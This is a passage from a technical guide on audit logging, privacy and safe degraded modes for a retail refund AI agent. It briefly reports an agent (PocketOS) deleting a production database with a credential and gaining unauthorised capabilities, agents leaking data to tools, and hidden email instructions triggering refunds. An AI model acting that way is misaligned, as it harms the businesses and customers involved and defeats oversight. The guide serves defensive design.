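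The refund agent is probably not high-risk, since processing ordinary refunds does not resemble the uses in Annex III. That could change if the retailer also let it assess customers' credit or screen job applicants. Even if the retailer has no legal duty to keep logs, keeping them for only six months is too short if its customers have two years to bring a claim.

### The ISO/IEC work on AI logging

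Article 12 lists the purposes of logging but few of the fields to record, so engineers will look to technical standards for the details. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are jointly preparing ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page, the standard describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. An operator would first assess what could go wrong and then choose which events to log.

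Voting on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 closed on 11 February 2026, according to the *ISO/IEC DIS 24970* page of Serbia's standards institute (ISS). *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached final draft by June, and StandICT.eu lists it at that stage.

A European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and is meant to connect it to the AI Act. According to VDE, a German technical association, its topics include choosing which events to log through risk management, monitoring by providers and deployers, and the special rules for biometric identification. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

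iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page shows that the draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. Even if that date holds, companies will have only about six months to adapt before the duties for Annex III systems begin. A company with a high-risk agent should therefore start from the text of Article 12 and the ISO/IEC final draft, and keep its log format easy to extend.

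## Protecting the people whose data the log holds

A log detailed enough to settle disputes about refunds also contains customers' messages, employees' decisions and sometimes working passwords. The retailer has to keep that data away from people who don't need it and delete it on time without breaking the hash chain.

### What an agent's log collects

An ordinary web server's log might show that a customer opened the returns page at 14:20. The refund agent's payloads contain her whole complaint, including the illness that made her miss the return deadline. If the agent searches a shared mailbox for her receipt, they also contain every email the search found, including other customers'.

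Little of the sensitive data that agents pass to tools and logs appears in their replies. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios each and found that agents passed sensitive data unfiltered to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. In over 65% of scenarios, sensitive data reached a tool or the log but not the answer to the user. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current rates may differ.

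Agents also read data they don't need. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tests whether agents query too long a period or open files despite an explicit confidentiality warning. If an agent fetches a year of orders to check one purchase, a log that stores full payloads keeps all those orders after the task ends, until the payload is deleted.

Credentials get into logs when people paste them into prompts or agents find them in files. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) examined 230,935 recorded sessions of a security-testing agent and found prompts containing API keys, access tokens and private keys. Another 1,758 sessions (0.76%) contained details of live systems, such as internal server names. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 24 access tokens in publicly shared sessions from real users. A full log of the PocketOS run would probably have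 contained the token the agent used to delete the database.

The log also records the model's guesses about people. Suppose the model, in its reasoning, describes a customer as "probably dishonest" because this is her third damage claim this year. Under the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The guess is therefore her personal data, even though she never supplied it and it may be wrong. Telling the model to be discreet doesn't reliably keep such data out of the log. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that models repeated users' sensitive data in their reasoning despite explicit instructions not to.

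### A record of the employees

Each approval entry identifies the supervisor and the time. If three supervisors share 300 approvals a day, the log will hold about 2,100 timed decisions for each of them after a month of 21 working days. A manager could use these to work out who is slowest, who refuses most often and when each person takes a break. Employees who instruct an agent directly leave an even fuller record, because their prompts show their mistakes and what they did not know.

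The log needs to hold some data about supervisors. For example, an approval two seconds after the request appeared suggests that the supervisor did not read it, which an auditor assessing human oversight needs to know. A company could also use that response time to score the supervisor's productivity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts this use through purpose limitation, which bars a company from reusing personal data for purposes incompatible with the one it collected the data for.

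The retailer should tell supervisors what the log records and why. It can replace their names with numbers, keep the list that matches numbers to names outside the log, and let investigators look up a name only for a specific incident. Reports on approval times can cover the whole team, which is enough to show whether people are approving refunds without reading them.

### What the GDPR requires of an append-only log

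If the retailer sells to people in the EU, three duties under the GDPR conflict with a log that nobody can edit:

- *Data minimisation* (Article 5) limits the retailer to the personal data it needs for its purpose.
- *Storage limitation* (also Article 5) requires it to erase the data once it has achieved that purpose and any legal retention period has ended.
- *Erasure* (Article 17) lets a customer demand deletion. There are exceptions, including for data the retailer needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim.

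The EDPB addressed the same conflict for blockchains in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Its reasoning also applies to a hash-chained log in the retailer's own database, because both designs deliberately make deletion difficult. However, such a log is not a blockchain, and parts of the guidelines exclude even a blockchain that one company runs for itself.

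The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the rules, or the lifetime of a chain as a reason to keep data that long. If the designers did not plan for deletion, the company may have to delete the entire chain. The EDPB therefore recommends keeping personal data outside the chain and storing only a proof that the data existed. The retailer can do this as *aiAuthZ* does, by keeping payloads outside the hash chain.

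### Whether a hash is personal data

A fingerprint can itself reveal personal data. An order number such as 58213 has five digits, so there are at most 100,000 possibilities. Anyone who finds a plain SHA-256 hash of an order number can hash all 100,000 in under a second and see which one matches. The same method works on phone numbers, and on email addresses if the attacker has a leaked list that includes them.

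A *keyed hash* prevents this by combining the number with a secret key before hashing, so nobody without the key can test guesses. The EDPB still treats a keyed hash as personal data. Once the company deletes the key, nobody should be able to link the hash to the number, provided the key never leaked and the algorithm remains unbroken.

The EDPB's advice is not entirely consistent. It recommends a keyed hash as proof when a company has to put personal data on a blockchain, but elsewhere advises against recording personal data there at all, whether in plain text, encrypted or hashed. The retailer can avoid the problem by publishing only the root of each Merkle tree.

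A root is probably not personal data for the timestamping service that receives it, because the service has no realistic way to identify a customer from it. The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines, which follow a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, accept that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. A company that hosts the log on the retailer's behalf has data protection duties even if it cannot identify any customer, because the EDPB judges such a supplier by what the retailer can identify.

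The definition of personal data may change. The European Commission has proposed redefining it in line with the ruling, but National Law Review reported that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed unease about the proposal in February 2026.

### What each technique costs an investigator

| Technique | How it protects people | What it costs an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before writing | Software removes secrets and personal details before it stores the entry | Nobody can recover what it removed, even by mistake |
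| Pseudonyms | "Customer 7731" replaces a name, and a separate table links the two | The investigator needs access to the table |
| Keyed hashes | A code computed with a secret key replaces an identifier | The investigator can search for a known customer but can't turn a code back into a name |
| Separate payloads | The full text sits in a restricted store, apart from the searchable metadata | The investigator has to request each text, which may have expired |
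| Key destruction | Deleting the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable | The text is gone for good |
| Logged access | Every reading of the log creates an entry of its own | A suspect who can see those entries learns of the investigation |

Redaction works best on secrets with a fixed format. Many API keys start with a standard prefix that software can search for, but that search will miss a password in an ordinary sentence. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a collection of agent failures, used an automatic filter followed by manual inspection of every record before release. The retailer can't inspect 10,000 runs a day by hand, so it should assume that some secrets get through and restrict access to the redacted text too.

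The software should redact only the logged copy, because *Leaky Thoughts* found that anonymising the reasoning the model was using made the agent less useful. The software should also replace each secret with a label, such as "refund agent's production credential". In the PocketOS case, where one later report named the wrong company's key, a label would have identified the credential without storing the token.

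Keeping secrets from the model altogether is safer still. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) proposes a vault that keeps credentials out of the model's input, so they can't reach the prompt, the reasoning or the log of either. However, a vault puts many credentials in one place. In June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to its store of users' secrets and advised affected users to replace theirs.

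Pseudonyms and keyed hashes both let an investigator link a customer's runs, which is how she would notice an agent splitting refunds. They also let anyone else with access build a profile of that customer. Neither hides a name that appears in the text of a message, so the payload needs separate protection.

With keyed hashes, the retailer has to decide how much data each key covers. If one key covers the whole log, the retailer can't cut the link to one customer without cutting the link to all of them. If the key changes every month, the retailer can let old links expire a month at a time, and an investigator searching two years of entries for one customer only has to compute 24 hashes. A separate key for each customer would allow individual erasure, but the retailer would need a table of customers and keys and would have to protect it as carefully as a table of pseudonyms.

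Shah and Kathrotia suggest combining keyed hashes for fixed identifiers with a restricted or encrypted store for the text that reviewers need. Ojewale and colleagues add that when someone exports evidence from the log, the system can record who inspected which entries and when. The retailer should keep those access records where the people under investigation can't read them.

### Disclosing three events out of a thousand

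Suppose an outside auditor needs to see three events out of a thousand: the blocked refund attempt, the payment and the email to the customer. The Flight Recorder encrypts every payload with a different key, so the retailer can disclose those three and nothing else. It derives the keys in two steps from one master secret:

`K_t = HKDF(master, epoch_id_t)`

`k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, event_id_i)`

HKDF is a standard function that turns one secret into many keys and that nobody can run backwards. The first line produces a key for each epoch, or batch of events, and the second produces a key for each event in it. The audit then has four steps:

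1. The retailer sends the three event keys, the encrypted payloads, and the record and inclusion proof for each event.
2. The auditor decrypts each payload.
3. She hashes the decrypted text and compares the result with the fingerprint in the event's record.
4. She uses the inclusion proof to check that record against the published root.

She can't work back from an event key to the epoch key, so the other 997 payloads remain unreadable.

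This protection depends on the retailer choosing what to hand over. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtains an epoch key, for example through a subpoena, can derive the key to every event in that epoch. Each epoch contains 100 events, drawn from many runs. If runs last five minutes and start evenly through the day, about 35 are in progress at any moment, and one customer's 40 events fall into about 14 epochs. The keys to those epochs would also open parts of about 70 other customers' conversations.

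The same structure makes erasure difficult. If the retailer deletes only an event key, it can recreate the key from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy the epoch's key material or encrypt it again under a new key. But by their formula the master secret can also recreate the epoch key, so deleting the epoch key alone isn't enough either. They say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can still be linked to a person.

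The retailer could solve both problems by generating a random key for each run and deriving that run's event keys from it. To erase one customer's conversation, it would delete one run key and every backup of it. At 32 bytes each, two years of run keys would take up about 234 MB.

The event's record would still contain a hash of the unencrypted payload, and a short payload is easy to guess. Someone who knows the wording of a refund request would only have to try 100,000 order numbers with 20,000 amounts up to $200, and a single graphics card can test those two billion combinations in seconds. The retailer should therefore add a long random number to each payload before hashing it. Destroying the run key then destroys the random number too, so the hash can't be used to check guesses.

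None of this stops a court from ordering the retailer to decrypt everything it holds. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest future work on proofs that would show an event complied with a policy without revealing the event's content. Those would help an auditor who accepts a proof, but a judge may insist on seeing the content itself.

### The OpenAI preservation order

A court can also stop a company from deleting data it has promised to delete. When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, OpenAI's policy is to erase it from its systems within 30 days unless the company has to keep the chat for legal or security reasons. That exception became important in a copyright case that The New York Times brought in late 2023.

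In January 2025 the newspapers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where users had asked for deletion or privacy laws required it.

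According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and most API customers. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu users. Business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were also unaffected, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers.

OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order in June. He reasoned that some users might delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The order also covered people who deleted chats for other reasons, who are presumably the majority.

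OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved in October. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the newspapers had named. In its October update, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the saved data and that it was not giving the data to anyone at that time.

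The newspapers obtained a different set of chats, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes as a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. Stein confirmed in January 2026 that OpenAI had to produce them. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court considered the users' privacy sufficiently protected because the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the parties could use the chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce another 88 million logs.

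The retailer should word its deletion promise to allow for court orders, as OpenAI did. It should also be able to keep one customer's runs, or one week's, while deleting the rest on schedule. A court might still demand everything, but Wang's question in January suggests that a company is more likely to avoid a blanket order if it has a narrower option ready.

### Protecting the $140 refund entry

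The table below applies these techniques to the complete refund entry shown earlier.

| Treatment | Content | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In clear | Run and event numbers, times, service mode, tool, amount, policy version and verdict, software versions, label of the credential | Software needs these to search the log and check the approval rule |
| Pseudonym | Supervisor 114 | An investigator can look up her name if there is a dispute |
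| Keyed hash | Order number, refund reference | An investigator can match them to a complaint or to the payment provider's list |
| Encrypted with the run's key | Customer's message, order record, text shown to the supervisor, payment service's response, model's reasoning | Only an investigation of this refund needs them |
| Never written | The credential itself, the customer's card number | No auditor's question depends on them |

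It is harder to decide what to do with the other customers' emails from the mailbox search. Those customers have nothing to do with this refund, but one of their emails might contain a hidden instruction that caused the agent to issue it. The retailer could encrypt these emails with a separate key and destroy that key after 30 days, unless someone has disputed the refund by then.

The unencrypted fields are still personal data, because the retailer can use its order system to link a $140 refund at 14:32 to a customer. They also need a retention limit. After two years, the retailer can delete whole epochs and keep only their linked roots, which are enough to verify the epochs that follow.

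### Fuller logs or sparer ones

The case for fuller logs is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* calls the inputs and outputs of each step essential for tracing a failure precisely, but warns that they may contain private information. Full records can also protect customers. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that she missed a deadline, the conversation log may be her only proof. Deleting records can also look suspicious. In July 2026, newspapers asked a court to punish OpenAI for what their lawyer called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

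The case for logging less is that every other protection can fail. Intruders steal keys, employees misuse their access and courts order disclosure, but none of them can get a record that doesn't exist. If the retailer kept the text of every run for two years, a thief could take 7.3 million conversations. If it kept the text of 3,500 runs a day for two years and the other 6,500 for only 30 days, a thief could take about 2.75 million.

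Keeping the text of payments and refused refunds for two years and the text of lookups for 30 days, as suggested earlier, is a reasonable compromise if encryption limits who can read it. The retailer can use the access log to adjust these periods. If investigators never open a lookup's text more than a week after the run, the retailer has little reason to keep it for 30 days.

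## Choosing the safe state and the steps down to it

The audit log lets the retailer account for what its agent did, but the retailer also has to decide in advance what the agent may still do while something is broken. Switching the agent off, the obvious choice, can also do harm.

### When stopping does harm

Halting an agent leaves its work as it stood. If a plant-control agent has opened a valve to drain a tank, the valve stays open. If a coding agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, neither database is complete. If a clinic's agent stops overnight, a patient's request for medicine may sit unread until morning.

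Operators of process plants have long dealt with this problem. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when equipment fails, operators try to move the plant to a safe operating mode without triggering a shutdown. For example, if a reactor's cooling is already at its limit, they can reduce throughput and keep the plant running.

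Older work in the theory of programming, flight control and automated driving helps in choosing a safe state for an agent.

### Deciding what to tolerate

Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, define a program's permitted behaviour by the constraints it can currently satisfy. While all of them hold, the program follows its *preferred specification*. When a change in its environment breaks one, it follows a looser specification, which permits extra behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". If *C* is the set of constraints that hold and *S(C)* is the set of permitted behaviours, then:

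`if C' ⊆ C, then S(C) ⊆ S(C')`

Losing a constraint can only add to what the designer tolerates. Because constraints can fail separately, the specifications branch, forming what Herlihy and Wing call a *relaxation lattice*. The refund agent has two constraints, so its lattice has four specifications.

| What still holds | What the retailer tolerates |
|---|---|
| Current order data and the fraud check | Nothing beyond normal service: a correct refund within minutes |
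| Fraud check only | A refund that waits until a person has checked the order |
| Current order data only | A refund that waits until the fraud check returns |
| Neither | Both delays, and an agent that can't say what the customer ordered |

None of the rows includes paying the same refund twice. To write the table, the retailer has to decide what it can tolerate when something fails and what it can never accept.

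Herlihy and Wing apply the method to more than crashed machines. One of their examples is a program that reads a value too soon after another program wrote it, a problem similar to the stale order data discussed below. Another is a program that acquires capabilities nobody authorised, as the PocketOS agent did.

A system with backup servers still needs a planned safe state and planned steps down to it. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) point out that a fault-tolerant system relies on assumptions, typically about how many parts can fail at once. When those assumptions are wrong, the system departs from its specification in ways that nobody designed.

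### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the *Simplex architecture*, a simple, trusted controller stands behind a complex one that nobody can fully verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the principle with a sorting program:

1. A fast program that nobody has verified tries to sort a list.
2. The surrounding code lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them.
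3. The code checks whether the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting.
4. If the result is wrong or late, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list.

The output is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that the guarantee would survive even if a person did the fast sorting.

A controller's commands are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the system would still be within its stability margin after the command. It rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other. The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

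For the refund agent, the equivalent question is whether the retailer could recover from the action. It could absorb a mistaken $60 refund but might never be able to restore a deleted order history. The simple component could be ordinary code that queues the customer's request for staff and sends a standard reply.

Sha requires that such a component be protected from corruption by faults in the complex part, run in time, and work correctly despite those faults. The first requirement rules out storing the queueing code where the agent can edit it. The third rules out a standard reply that the model has to write.

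In a tutorial, Vyas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language models in process plants. The model proposes a recovery action and separate software checks it. Basic checks cover whether the named equipment exists and whether the plant can move to the proposed state. A simulation can also show that a valid temperature setting is out of reach because the cooling is already at full power. If the software rejects the proposal, it returns the reason and the model tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, an engineered fallback takes over. The tutorial supplies two simulated plants for testing such systems but reports no performance figures.

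### Where an automated car stops

In automated driving, the safe state is called the *minimal risk condition*. BSI, Britain's national standards body, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. Where and how the vehicle stops depends on its location and what has failed. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might brake gently, pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop immediately.

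Standards bodies have struggled to define the term more precisely. ISO (2024) classifies the manoeuvres, from a stop in the traffic lane to a stop on the shoulder, and covers when a vehicle may switch between types. Under United Nations guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should finish at a full stop with its parking brake on, but the guidance doesn't specify how it gets there. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticises the main industry standard, SAE J3016, for leaving the condition ambiguous.

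"Minimal" is accurate, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is still in some danger. Pausing the retailer's agent also leaves some risk, mainly that customers will wait for money they are owed. Because "minimal" is ambiguous, the retailer should define the end state by conditions someone can check: no payment is in progress, the agent's payment credential no longer works, and every open request is in a queue that a named team reads.

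### From powers to requirements

The retailer can work out its modes in four steps:

1. List everything the agent can do.
2. Rank these powers by how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to reverse.
3. Write down what each power needs in order to be safe.
4. Remove the power whenever one of those things is missing.

The ranking below runs from the least to the most dangerous.

| Power | What it needs | What the harness does without it |
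|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Order database | Tells the customer that order details are unavailable |
| Draft an email or refund | A working model | Queues the request for staff |
| Send an email | Current order data and a working log | Saves the email as a draft |
| Refund up to $100 | The same, plus the fraud check and a model the retailer has tested | Asks for approval, or stops refunds |
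| Refund $100 to $200 | The same, plus a supervisor's approval | Holds the refund |

Step 3 usually reveals unwritten requirements. In the PocketOS case, deleting a storage volume was safe only if a backup existed elsewhere, and none of the agent's tools checked for one.

The harness has to carry out step 4, because a model might not act on its own judgement that something is wrong. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave small models a search tool that returned pages without the answer. In judgements collected separately, the models rated 76% to 97% of those pages useless, yet the agents rarely stopped as a result. The researchers also tested a rule that disabled the search tool after five "useless" verdicts in a row. But when the source recovered after five failures, the rule did worse than the unaided agent for the two Qwen3 models, though not for the other two models.

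Training may make models better at stepping down. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) rewards a model most for success, less for falling back and least for an error. A naive version of this method can produce a model that always falls back without attempting the task, but a modified version avoided that. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious model's error rate was 8.9%, compared with 79.1% under ordinary training, while its success rate fell by only 3.1%. An agent trained this way should need the harness to intervene less often, but the retailer still can't rely on it to give up a power it should no longer have.

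### The refund agent's five modes

The table of powers lists six requirements: the order database, current data, the model, the log, the fraud check and the supervisors. Any combination can fail, which makes 64 possible situations. The retailer can't design and test a mode for each situation, so it groups them into five modes.

| Mode | What the agent may do | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full operation | Pay refunds up to $100 alone and larger ones with approval | Everything works |
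| Approval required | Pay any refund, but only after a supervisor approves it | Order data are stale |
| Drafts only | Prepare refunds and emails for staff to send from their own accounts | The retailer has just changed the model |
| Read-only | Look up orders and pass requests to staff | The fraud check is down |
| Paused | Nothing; fixed code queues requests and sends a standard reply | The model is down, or the agent has behaved dangerously |

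"Approval required" and "drafts only" both involve a person, but the agent holds different credentials in each. Under "approval required", the agent's tool still makes the payment, so a faulty tool could send the wrong amount even after a person approves the refund. Under "drafts only", the harness withdraws the payment credential and a member of staff enters the refund in another system.

If two things fail together, the harness should use the more restrictive of the two modes. If the supervisors have gone home, it can't use the approval-required mode and should move down to a more restrictive one. OpenAI similarly advises developers to pause high-risk changes for human approval and to fail closed when no review is available.

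None of the five modes fits well when only the email service fails, because refunds are still safe. AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers* recommends letting operators turn off a single unreliable tool while the rest of the agent keeps working. The retailer can add a switch for each tool and use the five modes for faults that affect several powers at once.

### What stale order data cost

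Suppose the order database stops updating. The agent can still read it, but recent returns and refunds are missing, so each refund now has a 5% chance of being a wrong payment of $80. Continuing to issue refunds therefore costs an average of $4 per case. Stopping them costs $6 per case in lost service, such as extra phone calls and customers who shop elsewhere.

Review costs $1.50 in supervisor time, plus the cost of the errors the supervisor misses. Those missed errors cost $0.80 per case if supervisors catch 80% of errors, and $3.20 if they catch 20%.

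The drafts-only state takes more staff time, say $3 worth, because the person looks up the order in the warehouse's own system before paying. Suppose this check catches 95% of errors.

| Mode | Staff time or lost service | Wrong refunds | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operation | $0 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Approval required, 80% of errors caught | $1.50 | $0.80 | $2.30 |
| Approval required, 20% of errors caught | $1.50 | $3.20 | $4.70 |
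| Drafts only, with a warehouse check | $3.00 | $0.20 | $3.20 |
| Read-only or paused | $6.00 | $0 | $6.00 |

Approval is the cheapest choice if reviewers catch enough errors. It breaks even at a catch rate of 37.5%, where the errors caught are worth the $1.50 that review costs, and below that rate it is worse than doing nothing. At a catch rate of 25% or less, approval is never cheaper than both continuing and stopping, whatever the error rate.

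How well people review an agent's work has to be measured, but the low figure is quite plausible in this case. A supervisor who sees the same stale record as the agent cannot tell that the customer already received her money on Tuesday. The warehouse check is worth the extra work because it uses a different source.

The 5% chance of a wrong refund may also rise. If customers learn that the agent can't see recent refunds, some will ask for the same refund twice. Once the chance passes 7.5%, continuing costs more than stopping.

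Review also has limited capacity. The retailer described earlier has about 3,000 refunds a day, or 250 in two hours. At two minutes each, its three supervisors can review 180 in that time. If the other 70 customers have to wait, at $6 each, the two hours cost $834, compared with $1,000 for continuing and $1,500 for stopping all refunds. These totals leave out customers whom the agent wrongly refuses because of the stale data, so they slightly understate the cost of continuing.

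### A telescope with four levels

*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete chain of degraded modes on working equipment. The system uses language models to run a solar telescope at Ganyu, on the Chinese coast. Three sensing agents watch for clouds, solar flares and poor image quality, and a central model decides what to observe. The system is designed for remote stations with unreliable internet.

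| Level | What makes the decisions | Measured response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A remote language model, with advice from the sensing agents | Under 5 seconds from command to execution |
| 1 | A smaller model on site, with plain data summaries from the sensing agents | Under 0.1 seconds for a summary; none reported for the model |
| 2 | The rule-based scheduler that the telescope already had | Under 0.5 seconds |
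| 3 | Human operators | None reported |

A monitor repeatedly tests the connection to the remote model. After three failures in a row, each with a five-second timeout, the system drops to Level 1, and the whole switch takes less than 60 seconds. One successful call restores Level 0. On an unreliable connection, a single success is weak evidence of recovery, so the system could switch back and forth. The software changes level without restarting and logs each change with its time.

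Level 2 closely resembles the Boeing 777's secondary controller, since the scheduler had run the telescope for two and a half years before the language models were added. Every command also goes through separate checks, ending with physical stops and thermal fuses. These checks protect the telescope from damage, but they could still allow a harmless exposure that is scientifically useless.

Tong and colleagues say that the chain never leaves the telescope less capable than the old scheduler did. They have not yet shown this for Level 1. The site lacks the hardware to run the smaller model properly, so they have not compared its decisions with the remote model's. The missing comparison matters more than it would for an ordinary fallback, because they plan to cut the finished system off from outside networks, and the smaller model would then make the decisions every day.

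### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Some experienced engineers think designs like this do more harm than good. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks, by which he means different mechanisms for achieving the same result. In his blog post introducing the article (2019), he traces it to a 2006 internal document titled "Modes Considered Harmful".

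His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds, which came from a supply-chain database. The database couldn't keep up with the traffic, so engineers put a cache, a store of recent answers, on each web server. If a cache failed, its server would query the database directly.

This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up and the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they also stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

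Gabrielson uses cases like this to argue against fallbacks. Engineers can't easily test a fallback, because the conditions that trigger it are hard to reproduce. A bug in it can go unnoticed for years, until the people who wrote the code have forgotten how it works. The fallback also starts when the system is already in trouble, and may add to the load. And if the fallback were more reliable than the main mechanism, the company would use it all the time.

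He prefers to make the main path more reliable, or to return an error and let the calling program retry. Another option is to send data ahead of time to the systems that will need it. If a second path is essential, Amazon runs it continually in production so that engineers find its faults during normal operation.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, now gives agent builders advice that sounds like the opposite. It warns that when an agent is built as a single block, every fault becomes a full-system fault. It recommends defining a fallback for each layer, such as a cached answer, another model, or only the current conversation when long-term memory is down. It rates the risk of ignoring this advice as high.

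Much of the conflict disappears once the retailer distinguishes removing the agent's powers from adding new mechanisms. In read-only mode, the agent runs the same lookup code that it runs 10,000 times a day, and the harness blocks everything else. Approval-required mode uses the path that larger refunds take every day. Neither mode contains code that runs only in an emergency, so Gabrielson's objection about hidden bugs applies little to them. It applies fully to a backup fraud check or a second payment provider that the retailer has never used in production.

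His point about load also applies to the retailer's modes. On a normal day the three supervisors approve 300 refunds. If stale data causes all 3,000 to go to them, they will be overloaded, as Amazon's database was in 2001, and will either fall behind or start approving refunds without reading them. The harness should cap the queue and move further requests down to read-only.

### Replacing the model with a weaker one

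AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP01 Design modular, fault-tolerant agentic reasoning components* recommends switching to another model when a model's provider has an outage. This is a fallback in Gabrielson's sense. A weaker model is also not the kind of simple controller that Sha describes, because a smaller language model is no easier to verify than a large one, whereas the 747's control laws were easier to understand than the 777's.

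Some systems already substitute one model for another, sometimes for reasons other than an outage. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, when automatic classifiers detected suspicious cybersecurity activity in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI sent the requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic but acknowledged that legitimate work would sometimes trigger it. The request logs showed which model had answered, but at first only a test version of one program notified users, so others could have been working with a different model without knowing it.

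The switching mechanism can also fail. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, software chose which version of the model answered each ChatGPT question. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that this software broke for part of a day and that chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Willison (2025) reproduces a fuller statement, in which Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

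In July 2026 a provider's errors disrupted GPT-5.3-Codex on GitHub's coding assistant for about two and a half hours. *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (GitHub, 2026) says that GitHub rerouted traffic automatically, but not whether the traffic went to another model. A customer investigating a bad change from that afternoon would want to know whether another model had made it.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured how switching models in the middle of a task affects the results. They used 500 real software problems and two pairs of models, and made each switch at one of seven points in the first half of a typical run. The new model always started with the files as the old one had left them. In one condition it also received the full record of the old model's work, and in another it received none.

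| Problems solved | Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model throughout | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Switch to weaker model, with full record | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Switch to weaker model, without record | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Weaker model throughout | 54.6% | 63.6% |

The weaker model did better when it could read the stronger one's work, but the record hurt performance when switching back to the stronger model. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full record, it solved 69.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% without the record and 79.2% when Opus worked alone from the start. Abandoning Haiku's attempt and starting again with Opus solved more problems than continuing with the record, and cost $0.90 per problem instead of $1.61.

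Ganz and colleagues ran each problem only once per condition, and solving software problems is a poor guide to whether a model will follow a refund policy. In their smaller test, which is closer to customer service, users revealed their requirements gradually and gave the last details after the switch to the weaker model. With the Claude models, switching down in this test preserved only 31% of the stronger model's advantage, compared with 50% on the software problems. If a customer mentioned only in her final message that the parcel went to her old address, the weaker model would have to notice.

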